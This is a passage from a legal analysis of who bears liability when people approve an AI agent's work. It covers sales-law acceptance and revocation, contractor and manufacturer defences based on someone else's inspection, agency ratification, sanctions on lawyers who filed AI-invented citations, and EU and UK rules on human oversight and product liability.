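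Lancaster argued that the defects were not substantial, since a mechanic had estimated the repairs at $720, or 8% of the price. But the estimate was a minimum that excluded any damage inside the transmission, and the loader had not worked since the sale. The court considered both the buyer's needs and the objective seriousness of the defects. It also held that a buyer whose reasonable inspection misses a defect normally meets the "difficulty of discovery" condition, unless the defect is reasonably apparent or the buyer has special expertise. On 17 February 1989 it upheld the jury's verdict, and Kesner got the $9,000 back.

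The reference to expertise could hurt a company whose own engineers review the code. The company might do better to argue that it relied on the seller's assurances, which is an alternative to showing that the defect was hard to discover. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a legal study guide, describes *North American Lighting v. Hopkins* (1994), in which a manufacturer tested an aiming device and found it inaccurate at two checkpoints. The manufacturer accepted the device anyway because the seller said that additional software would fix the problem, but the software never did. The court allowed the manufacturer to revoke its acceptance. The manufacturer had known about the inaccuracy, but it hadn't known that the device would fail even with the new software.

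How long a buyer may take to revoke acceptance depends heavily on what it does in the meantime. The *Sales and Leases Outline* contrasts a distributor of powdered milk with a distributor of pasta. The milk distributor heard in September that its milk might be contaminated with melamine and looked for a suitably licensed laboratory, but found one only in March. It revoked shortly after getting the results, which was soon enough. The pasta distributor learned in July that its new packaging system would never work with its product but waited until December to revoke, which was too late even though the delay was shorter.

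Buyers usually have longer to revoke acceptance than to report a breach because they tend to revoke only after attempts to sort out the problem have failed, according to the official comment published by the D.C. Council. But a notice of revocation generally has to include more than a notice of breach. An email that reports wrong invoices protects the company's claim for damages, but it does not tell the contractor that the company is returning the system.

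### Flaw B on day 100

The table shows the company's position when it discovers flaw B, assuming that the contractor delivered the system on the day the engineer signed.

| Rule | What the company must do | Time left on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, section 2-602 | Reject the system | None, because the company has accepted it |
| Code, section 2-607(3)(a) | Report the breach | A reasonable time |
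| Code, section 2-608 | Revoke acceptance | A reasonable time, usually longer than for reporting |
| Code, section 2-725 | Sue | About 1,360 days, or 265 if the contract cut the limit to one year |
| CISG, Article 39 | Describe the defect to the contractor | A reasonable time, and at most about 630 days |
| German section 377 | Report the defect | Probably a few days |

The contractor's best reply is that the company should have noticed earlier. At least three month-ends have passed, so some customers have already received wrong invoices. Suppose one of them complained on day 35, the support desk refunded the $40, and nobody told the engineers. The contractor will say that the reporting period started then and that the company has wasted 65 days. Under the Code, the delay might still be reasonable, particularly if the complaint looked like a one-off. In Germany, the company would be in serious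 trouble. ADVANT Beiten notes that the buyer has to prove that the defect was hidden, when the buyer discovered it, and that the buyer sent the notice in time.

Revocation is possible but doubtful. If the contractor can correct the refund module in an afternoon, a court may well decide that flaw B does not substantially impair the value of the whole system. The company has a better case if it can no longer trust any of its invoices. Revocation is also difficult in practice because the buyer must stop treating the goods as its own and hold them for the seller, just as if it had rejected them. In *Kesner* the court observed that a car buyer who keeps driving after discovering a defect may have waived it. The company can't easily stop sending invoices, and if it returns to the old code, it still has to deal with 100 days of records in the new system. It will usually do better to report the flaw,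 ask for a repair and claim damages.

### When others have edited the software

The "substantial change" condition was written for things that wear out. The *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that the condition spares sellers from taking back goods that have lost much of their value since delivery, without letting minor changes defeat the buyer's claim. Buyers can sometimes alter goods considerably without this counting as a substantial change. In a 2008 case that the Hawaii State Legislature summarises, a federal court held that a subcontractor hadn't substantially changed vinyl louvers by cutting them and installing them in windows.

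Software in use changes constantly. By day 100, the company's engineers may have added a currency, rewritten the discount rules and connected the system to a new payment provider. An agent could make hundreds of such edits in a week. The contractor can then argue that the system the company wants to return has changed substantially since it was accepted, and that one of the edits caused the double-counting.

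The company can answer the argument about causation by testing the accepted version, if it has kept a copy. It can also offer to return that copy, which has not deteriorated. The contractor can find little in the rule's purpose to counter that offer, but a court might still treat the live system, with its converted records and later additions, as the goods.

Edits that respond to the flaw are safer. If the company patches the refund module to stop overcharging people, it can say that the defect caused the change, which the condition allows. It can't say that about adding a currency. A company that wants to be able to revoke acceptance should therefore keep a runnable copy of the accepted version and record the reason for each later edit.

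Returning only the refund module probably won't work either. The Code allows a buyer to revoke acceptance of part of a delivery only if that part is a "commercial unit", meaning the trade treats it as a single whole, and few people buy a refund module separately. The German decision of 1993 instead let the customer return the hardware along with the faulty software, because neither was any use to the customer without the other.

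### What short windows protect, and what they cost

A contractor has good reasons to want an early deadline. Once it passes, the contractor can treat the payment as earned and move its staff to other work. Early notice of a flaw also lets the contractor investigate while the agent's logs exist and the same model is available to rerun the job. It can then repair the flaw before the damage grows, which helps the company too. If 50 refunds of $40 cross each month-end, every month of delay adds $2,000 in overcharges and 50 more corrections.

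A deadline in calendar days can pass before the software first runs the faulty function. Flaw B can appear only when a refund crosses a month-end. A 14-day window that starts on a random day has slightly less than a 50% chance of including a month-end, and the customer may not see the error until the next invoice. For a flaw in an annual tax statement, the chance is about one in 26. The engineer could use the system diligently every day of the window and have nothing to report.

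A short window also weakens the contractor's incentive to look for defects that are slow to appear, because the contractor pays only for those that appear in the first two weeks and the company pays for the rest. Starting the reporting period at discovery avoids this but leads to arguments about when the company should have noticed the defect. The Code and the CISG take this approach despite those arguments, and add an outer limit of years. Even under section 377, the buyer keeps its claim for defects that a proper examination would have missed. For flaw B, then, a 14-day clause that makes acceptance final is a greater risk to the company than any of these statutes.

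## When does another person's approval fail to protect the maker?

The rules on acceptance and time limits determine what a buyer can claim from a contractor. When faulty work harms someone other than the buyer, the contractor may argue that another person examined and approved the work and should now answer for it. Courts have considered versions of this defence for buildings, consumer goods and medicines. Agency law covers the related question of when people who approve an act after it is done become bound by it.

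These rules apply to an AI agent's work mainly by analogy. Most concern injury or property damage, whereas the overcharged customers in the billing example lost only money. Negligence law in the United States and England rarely lets people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. The courts' reasoning about approval is therefore more useful here than the remedies they awarded.

### The accepted-work rule and its decline

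American courts long held that once an owner had accepted a building contractor's work, the contractor was no longer liable to outsiders, even if the contractor had been careless. One reason was privity, the idea that a contractor owes care only to the other party to the contract, which came from *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). In that case, an English court rejected an injured mail-coach driver's claim against the firm that had contracted with the Postmaster General to maintain the coach. The other reason was causation. An Indiana court explained in 1896 that if a traveller is hurt on a badly built bridge, the city that accepted the bridge stands between the builder's carelessness and the injury.

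Privity began to collapse in 1916, when New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a carmaker could be liable to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Contractors were protected for longer. The Indiana Supreme Court ended their protection in injury cases in *Peters v. Forster* (2004). Donald Forster had attached a second-hand ramp to a family's house with "a couple of screws", and Wayne Peters slipped on it after delivering a meal. The trial court dismissed the claim against Forster because the family had accepted and paid for the work. The Supreme Court revived the claim, quoting a Montana decision that called it a "legal fiction" that owners who accept work fully understand its defects. Owners usually hire contractors because they lack that knowledge.

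Three years later, in *Davis v. Baugh Industrial Contractors* (2007), the Washington Supreme Court rejected the rule, as 37 states had already done. A subcontractor had buried plastic pipes at a processing plant, and the owner accepted the project in 1997. In December 2000 the owner suspected a leak. Alan Davis, the foreman of the crew looking for it, was in the excavated hole when a wall collapsed and a concrete block fatally injured him.

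The majority said that an owner's failure to fix a defect is often foreseeable, so it shouldn't automatically end the contractor's liability. Much of a contractor's work is now inside conduits or underground, and owners often can't recognise poor work. Protecting careless contractors also gives them less reason to be careful. If contractors need an end date for liability, the court said, a statute of repose is a simpler way to set one.

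The dissent replied that the owner had specified the pipes, had an independent company inspect them and could have ordered changes before accepting the work. Owners and contractors should be free to decide who carries which risk, for example when an owner chooses a cheaper product that won't last as long. That is a good reason to hold the owner to its agreement with the contractor, but Davis was not a party to that agreement.

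Even without the rule, contractors are not liable for every defect, because the injured person must still show that the contractor's carelessness foreseeably caused the injury. The Indiana Supreme Court also said that a contractor who follows the owner's plans isn't careless unless the plans are obviously dangerous. This excuse applies to agent work only if the company supplied the faulty instruction. An engineer's approval of a plan the agent wrote does not count as supplying it.

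### Where acceptance still protects the contractor

Some states kept the rule for patent defects. The leading Florida case is *Slavin v. Kay*, which the Florida Supreme Court decided in 1958 and partly reversed on rehearing in January 1959. A motel washbasin came off the wall and knocked a guest to the floor 13 months after a plumbing company finished installing it. The company's president had personally inspected the work, and county inspectors had apparently approved it.

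The court at first ruled for the plumber. On rehearing, it held that acceptance protects a contractor only from liability for dangers that an owner or intermediary "could discover and remedy". There was evidence that the basin sat badly on its bracket in a way an ordinary inspection would not reveal, so the claim against the plumber could continue. The motel was not liable, for much the same reason.

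The process in a later Florida case, *McIntosh v. Progressive Design and Engineering*, closely resembled a code review. Officials reviewed a company's traffic signal plans and sent electronic comments. One official warned that drivers at the large interchange might see the wrong signal. The company replied, and the state transportation department approved the reply. The court applied *Slavin* in the designer's favour, which Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Slavin Doctrine Lives and Breathes* presents as a victory for design professionals. The department's approval was a strong defence because its own reviewer had raised the problem.

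California's version depends on whether the danger is apparent, not just whether the defective part is visible. In the California Court of Appeal's *Sanchez v. Swinerton & Walberg* (1996), rain collected on a landing and ran towards a doorway, where a visitor slipped. The owner's staff had already put down sandbags. The court held that the contractors weren't liable because the danger was obvious and the owner could have rejected or corrected the work.

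This distinction matters for software, because a reviewer can usually see all the code. The engineer could see the refund module containing flaw B, the double-counted refund, but the danger wasn't apparent. The court added that a latent defect becomes patent once the owner discovers it. By analogy, if the company learns about flaw B on day 35 and keeps sending invoices, the contractor has a better defence for the later invoices.

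Contractors in Pennsylvania can now be liable for injuries caused by defects the owner knew about. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court case *Brown v. City of Oil City* (2023), contractors had rebuilt a library's concrete steps, which soon began to crumble. The city told one of them in February 2012 that the steps were dangerous, but nobody repaired them. In November 2015, Kathryn Brown tripped on the steps and suffered a fatal head injury. The court held that the contractors could be liable even if the defect was obvious. It relied partly on a principle in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, that a manufacturer remains liable even if someone else had a duty to inspect the product. The city could also be liable for failing to act, and it had already settled for $500,000.

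Indiana still protects the contractor where the work endangers only property. In *US Automatic Sprinkler v. Erie Insurance Exchange* (2023), extracted by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a sprinkler malfunction flooded a commercial building, and tenants who had no contract with the contractor could not recover their losses from the contractor. The majority reasoned that commercial tenants know what their property is worth and can insure it, while the contractor may not know what is at risk. Justice Goff replied that contractors can buy insurance too, and that some victims are residents who can't afford it. The Indiana Lawyer's *COA reverses summary judgment in moldy building dispute* reports that the Indiana Court of Appeals later let a property claim proceed because a jury might find that the faulty work had foreseeably endangered people.

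### Intermediate examination in English law

In English law, a maker's liability can depend on whether it could expect someone else to examine the product. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said she had become ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. Her friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if it sells a product "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination" before they use it. The café owner could not have seen into the bottle without opening it.

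Later cases made it harder for manufacturers to rely on a theoretical chance of inspection. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), a man developed severe dermatitis from chemicals left in woollen underwear. The Privy Council held the manufacturer liable because the defect was hidden and the manufacturer expected customers to wear the garments as sold. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), engineers repaired a lift carelessly and it fell, injuring a visitor. The Court of Appeal held the engineers liable, although the building's owner could in theory have had their work checked. The owner was not liable because he had hired a competent firm and lacked the skill to check the repair himself.

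A maker is better protected if it had good reason to expect someone to examine its product. In *Evans v Triplex Safety Glass* (1936), a windscreen shattered about a year after the claimant bought the car. The claim against the glassmaker failed, partly because the car manufacturer had a chance to examine the glass and partly because the glass might have been strained when it was fitted.

*Kubach v Hollands* (1937) is probably the most helpful case for AI vendors. A wrongly labelled chemical exploded during a school experiment and injured a pupil. The supplier had stated on its invoice to the retailer that the chemical must be examined and tested before use. The retailer neither tested it nor passed on the warning, so it was liable to the pupil and could not recover its loss from the supplier.

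An AI vendor whose terms require customers to test all output can make the same argument. It is convincing if an ordinary test would have found the flaw, as a chemical test would have in *Kubach*, but much less so for flaw B, because the instruction to "test all output" doesn't specify testing a refund that crosses a month-end.

### Doctors and medicines

The manufacturer of a prescription medicine in the United States can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary", someone who can weigh the medicine's risks against the needs of a particular patient. The doctor's decision to prescribe protects the manufacturer against a claim that it failed to warn the patient only if the warning to the doctor was adequate. In many US courts, the manufacturer can also escape liability for an inadequate warning if the doctor already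 knew about the risk, because a better warning would not have changed the doctor's decision.

In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), Canada's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can rely on a doctor to warn patients only if the doctor knows roughly as much about the risks as the manufacturer does. A woman's breast implant had ruptured, and the manufacturer had not adequately warned her surgeon about that risk. She didn't have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a proper warning.

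A manufacturer can also undermine its own warning. In *Stevens v Parke, Davis* (1973), a patient died after taking an antibiotic that could cause a fatal blood disorder. The company had published warnings, but California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the company had cancelled out those warnings by promoting the drug too heavily. The doctor's carelessness did not protect the company, because the promotion made careless prescribing foreseeable. A vendor risks a similar argument if it advertises an agent as able to work unsupervised while its terms tell customers to check everything.

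The protection also depends on someone making a medical judgment. In *Reyes v Wyeth* (1974), a nurse gave a baby a polio vaccine at a public clinic, and no doctor considered whether the vaccine suited that child. A federal appeals court therefore held that the manufacturer had to make sure a warning reached the parents. Sign-off is similar when an engineer routinely approves every change the agent proposes without considering each one.

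An AI vendor can't warn about flaw B specifically, because it doesn't know the flaw exists. But it may know that its agent often makes mistakes with dates that cross accounting periods. Telling reviewers this would help them much more than a general notice that output may contain errors.

### Ratification in agency law

In agency law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) requires both to consent to this relationship. An AI agent can't give legal consent, so it isn't an agent in this sense. Under the Restatement, a principal can ratify only the acts of an agent or someone claiming to be one, as the Institute notes in its account of a 2018 case. Ratification is therefore only an analogy for sign-off, but a close one, because both involve approving something after it has happened.

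If an agent does something without authority and the principal later ratifies it, the law treats the act as authorised from the start. DeMott, who was the Restatement's official reporter, writes in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to specific conduct. She describes a lawyer who settled a client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to assume this, because nothing the client had signed said that accepting the fund's money would have that effect.

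Ratification can also end the principal's claims against the agent. DeMott points out that this can be unfair to principals who ratify only to avoid a bigger loss, and that the law tends to soften the effect. The subscription company, for example, might keep using the billing system because it can't stop sending invoices, without meaning to forgive the contractor.

Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification made without knowledge of the material facts doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of lacking that knowledge. It does bind a principal who knew they lacked it and ratified anyway. A court may infer that the principal made this choice if they knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but didn't investigate.

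In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that a marketing company had not ratified its agent's unlawful text messages, because it didn't know they were unlawful and had seen nothing that called for an investigation. The court said that knowing an agent was engaged in "an otherwise commonplace marketing activity" was not a red flag (quoted in Manatt's *No Vicarious Liability Without Ratification, Ninth Circuit Rules*).

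The warning signs were much stronger in the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019). A company that owned student loans had audited its debt collectors in 2000, 2009 and 2010. Each audit found that they were calling borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not approved. The company recommended corrective action but kept accepting the money those collectors brought in. The majority held that a jury could find the company had ratified unlawful calls. Judge Bybee dissented, partly because he saw no real evidence of ratification.

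### Knowledge, inspection and the power to refuse

The table compares what each rule requires of the person who approves. It uses the version of the accepted-work rule that survives in Florida and California.

| Rule | Must the approver know the facts? | Must the approver be able to find the defect? | Must the approver be able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted work | No, if a reasonable inspection would reveal them | Yes | Yes, or be able to correct the work |
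| Intermediate examination | No, though a warning helps the maker | Yes, and the maker must have reason to expect an examination | Usually, since the examiner must be able to prevent the harm |
| Learned intermediary | Yes, normally from the maker's warning | No | Yes, the doctor decides whether to prescribe |
| Ratification | Yes, unless the approver knowingly takes the risk | Not as a separate condition, but warning signs may call for investigation | Yes, the principal must have a choice |

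The power to refuse is easy to overlook because an owner who accepts a building normally has it. An engineer who signs off on a system often doesn't. If a manager has already promised customers that the system will start on Monday, the engineer may be able to report problems but not stop the release. The company can still stop it, so the contractor can rely on the company's approval if the other conditions are met. The engineer's lack of power is a reason not to blame the engineer, but it doesn't by itself strengthen the company's claim against the contractor.

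For an outsider, it also matters whether approval replaces the maker's liability or only adds someone else's. In Florida, a motel that accepts an obviously loose basin takes over the plumber's liability, while in Pennsylvania both can be liable. Ratification usually adds a defendant too. In *Henderson*, the debt collectors could be liable for unlawful calls whether or not the loan company had approved them.

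### Signing work unread

Suppose the engineer approves the billing system knowing that they have opened neither the code nor the test report. If section 4.06 applied by analogy, the engineer could not disown the approval just by saying they didn't know what was in the system. That seems right for flaw A, the missing purchase-order number, because the test report lists it and the engineer chose not to look.

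Flaw B is harder. On a broad reading of the exception, anyone who signs work unread accepts the risk of whatever it contains. The contractor can add that nobody forced the company to approve the system that day, and that people who sign contracts unread are usually bound by them. But this reading would also bind careful reviewers, because nearly every reviewer of a long task knows that some of it remains unread, including an engineer who spends two careful hours on five days of work.

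A narrower reading would hold the company only to flaws that a reasonable review would have revealed. Section 4.06 doesn't state this limit, but other parts of agency law support it. DeMott says that open-ended consent is not enough for ratification. Under the Restatement's section 8.06, on consent to an agent's disloyalty, principals may say that they do not wish to know the facts, but even then they consent only to a specific act or to a type of act that they could reasonably expect in the ordinary course. On this reading, the engineer's failure to read the work makes no difference to flaw B, because we have assumed that a competent reviewer would have missed it.

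The answer could change if the company had been warned. If the agent had double-counted payments in two earlier projects and the company had kept approving its work without extra tests, the case would look more like *Henderson* than *Kristensen*, because the company would have had good reason to check how the new system counted refunds.

What the maker knows also matters. Suppose the contractor can see from its logs that the engineer approved a 9,000-line change four seconds after opening it, and had done the same with the previous 30 changes. The contractor could still say that the company chose not to look. But if the software then injured an outsider, the contractor would struggle to argue that it had expected someone to examine the work before use.

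## What do today's laws and contracts say about people who approve AI output?

Legislators wrote few of today's rules with AI agents in mind, and the effect of approving an agent's work depends on which law applies. Someone who approves AI output before publication can become answerable for it. Under data protection law and US medical software rules, human review counts only if the reviewer could have reached a different result. The EU's new product liability rules keep the maker liable to an injured person even if somebody else should have caught the defect. These rules apply directly to AI output, unlike most older doctrines on approval, but courts have hardly begun to apply them to agents.

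### Approving a text before publication

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement deals with harm that AI causes unintentionally. It isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

Suppose the subscription company has an agent write a blog post that falsely says a competitor's director has a fraud conviction, and a marketing manager reads and approves it. The director can sue anyone who counts as a publisher. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce would ask who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone who manually reviews the output before it is published is more likely to meet that test.

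The company can't solve this by leaving the post unread. It is also more likely to count as a publisher if it deliberately uses AI to make public statements in the course of its business. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no person reviewed. This is probably because, under the Defamation Act 2013, the defence of honest opinion fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion, and the public interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. It is hard to argue that anyone held that opinion or belief if nobody read the post.

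Defamation law also gives careful reviewers unusually little protection. A publisher can be liable for a false statement without being careless, so the manager's approval may count against the company even if no sensible check would have exposed the error. The rule for latent defects is almost the reverse.

Approval doesn't necessarily free others from responsibility, either. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report in *New tech old law part 2* that even the developer of the underlying model might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

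### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Courts have dealt far more often with lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI system made up. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two such incidents together. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before relying on them in their professional work. Lawyers who use someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if a trainee had done the work.

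The possible penalties range from public criticism and costs orders to a police referral. But carelessness alone is not contempt of court, which requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the two lawyers did not face contempt proceedings. The court also said that in future hearings of this kind it would ask whether the people running law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent misuse.

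The California Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). A lawyer had filed briefs full of fabricated quotations and said he hadn't known that AI could invent them. The court said that lawyers have a basic duty to read the authorities they cite. It fined him $10,000, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025), and ordered him to send the opinion to his client.

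An invented case is a patent defect, because a reviewer who searches for it in a database will find in a minute or two that it isn't there. Looking up every case in a brief with 30 citations takes an hour at most. Checking that each real case supports the argument takes longer, but lawyers had to do that before AI existed. Courts can therefore easily decide what a reasonable inspection would have included. These lawyers, like the engineer who never opened the page listing flaw A (the missing purchase-order number), missed something that an ordinary check would have shown them.

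The rulings give much less guidance on flaws that review would probably miss. Suppose an agent searches 200,000 documents for a lawsuit and overlooks one important email. The lawyer could be sure of finding it only by repeating the search, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent, so a rule that lawyers must personally check everything can't work here. The Taskforce even suggests that an English commercial solicitor might be negligent for not telling a client that AI could help with such a search. It is more sensible to ask whether the lawyer tested the tool and sampled its results as a competent colleague would have.

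Judges can also treat signers of the same document differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The late handover didn't excuse him from the duty to check, though it may have helped him avoid a fine.

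A careless signature can also harm people other than the signer. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Ending a case can hurt a client who never saw the citations.

### What English law expects of professionals and their employers

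Outside the courtroom, the Taskforce applies the ordinary test of reasonable care and skill. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this failure can include not reading a particular output before giving it to a client, as well as not identifying and dealing with the system's tendency to make certain errors. A professional who reads every page of a report might therefore still be negligent if they know nothing about the tool that produced it.

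A reviewer can take reasonable care and still miss an error. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI system that turns out to be wrong. The clinician will argue that they were not negligent, and if that argument succeeds, the patient will have to consider a claim against the system's developer or supplier.

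The Taskforce's radiologist example shows when that claim might succeed. The developer of a tool for reading scans may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would have trouble detecting them, and that the errors would cause harm. So the difficulty that excuses the radiologist also helps the patient's case against the developer. Mandagere notes that the Taskforce relies here on *Hollis v Dow Corning*, the Canadian breast implant case.

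A company that develops a general-purpose model is much less exposed to liability, because it is harder to show that it should have foreseen a particular use. The patient must still prove that somebody was careless. If nobody was, the Taskforce's view is that the patient bears the loss, because the risk of harm "lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The UK's strict liability for defective products, which doesn't depend on carelessness, is unlikely to help the patient if the AI is software that isn't part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit.

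The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the relevant factors, which include how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised. The words "and/or" leave open which of the two is liable, and that is difficult to settle because a company and its vendor will each say that the other should have been supervising the system.

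Some organisations are liable however carefully their staff review the work. A hospital trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, which means that it remains responsible even when it hands the task to someone else. A&O Shearman explains that a trust could be liable for a fault in an outside developer's diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then ask a court to make the developer contribute. So a careful review might clear the clinician but not the trust. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that such duties are rare, though employers, schools and prisons can have them. A company that sends out invoices probably has no such duty.

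The Taskforce also discusses contributory negligence, a defence that reduces damages if the injured party was partly at fault. If the company suffers a $10,000 loss and a court holds it one-quarter responsible, it recovers $7,500. The Taskforce says the defence can never reduce a claim to nothing. Its examples of fault include a user who ignores an AI system's instructions and one who does nothing when errors first appear. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes another example, a driver who knowingly follows an AI-suggested route across soft tidal sands and gets stuck.

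In the billing case, this defence would matter most if the company had kept sending invoices after a customer complained on day 35 about flaw B, the double-counted refund. It would matter much less if the engineer had reviewed the code sensibly and missed the flaw. English courts don't normally allow the defence if the vendor promised a particular result rather than just reasonable care. The defence also wouldn't reduce what the company owes its customers, who had no part in the engineer's review.

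Good records help reviewers in such disputes. If a professional should have recorded why they considered an output reliable but didn't, a court may give the claimant the benefit of the doubt on points that the missing record makes hard to prove. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, cite advice from Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the Taskforce, that lawyers should check AI output and keep an audit trail of their checks.

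### When a human decision has to be real

The rules in EU data protection law depend instead on whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented, but safeguards still apply, usually including the right to have a human intervene.

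Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, and a recruiter approves 300 rejections in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. A recruiter who approves whatever the agent proposes doesn't meet that standard. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test in statute, based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

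The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

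The court was worried that if only the lender's decision counted, the applicant might be unable to find out how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and the agency had no duty to explain. Under the judgment, a company whose AI system supplies recommendations for a customer to approve may itself have made the decision for the purposes of Article 22 if the customer nearly always follows them. But Article 22 doesn't cover who pays when a reviewer makes a real decision and still misses a hidden error.

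The EU's AI Act requires makers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to make human oversight possible in practice. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than the evidence warrants. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

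A company that gave its recruiter 12 seconds per applicant would have trouble showing that it had provided that support. Article 26 places the duty on the deployer, so the recruiter wouldn't be at fault under it for the company's schedule.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, an ordinary billing system is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also doesn't set out who must compensate people for harm. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with compensation claims but later dropped it.

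Under US federal law, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt from the rules for medical devices, but only if the professionals can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however clear its explanations are.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies this rule, revised its guidance in January 2026. It recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and what its known limitations are. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify because the clinician may not have time to review the recommendation independently. The revision also relaxed the agency's position on software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to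 enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption gives makers an unusually direct reason to help reviewers, because explaining their software well enough may let them avoid a costly regulatory process. But a clear explanation can still omit the problem. A clinician who reads that a tool recommends a dose based on weight and kidney function may not notice that it converts pounds to kilograms incorrectly for a few patients. The exemption also covers only whether the FDA regulates the software as a device. If the wrong dose injures someone, a court will decide separately whether the maker, the clinician or the hospital is liable.

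### Laws that keep the maker liable

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is the clearest current example of a law that holds a maker liable even if someone else failed to catch the defect. It expressly treats software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused their injury. Courts can presume some of this if it is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

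Suppose a contractor uses an agent to write software that calculates medicine doses for a hospital. The hospital's engineer approves it without noticing an error, and a patient receives too much of a drug. Under Article 13, the patient can claim the full amount from the contractor even if the engineer was careless, because a third party's act or omission that contributed to the harm doesn't reduce the contractor's liability to the patient. The contractor may then seek a share from the hospital under national law. A court can reduce the patient's compensation if the patient was also at fault.

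The contractor has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. This test is much harder to meet than the one for a latent defect. A competent reviewer might reasonably miss a dosing error that appears only at certain body weights, but the defence fails if a known testing method would have exposed it.

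Liability is less clear if the hospital runs the agent itself. The patient could argue that the agent was defective because it wrote dangerous code, but the agent's vendor would reply that its product was the agent, not the dose calculator. The hospital might be the calculator's manufacturer, since the directive's definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use. A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product outside the original maker's control. Agents make it much easier for a company to do that without thinking of itself as a software developer.

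The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. These periods are longer than the four years that US sales law usually gives a buyer to sue. The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the customers overcharged by $40 because of flaw B.

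California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law applies both to the company that runs an agent and to the vendor that built it.

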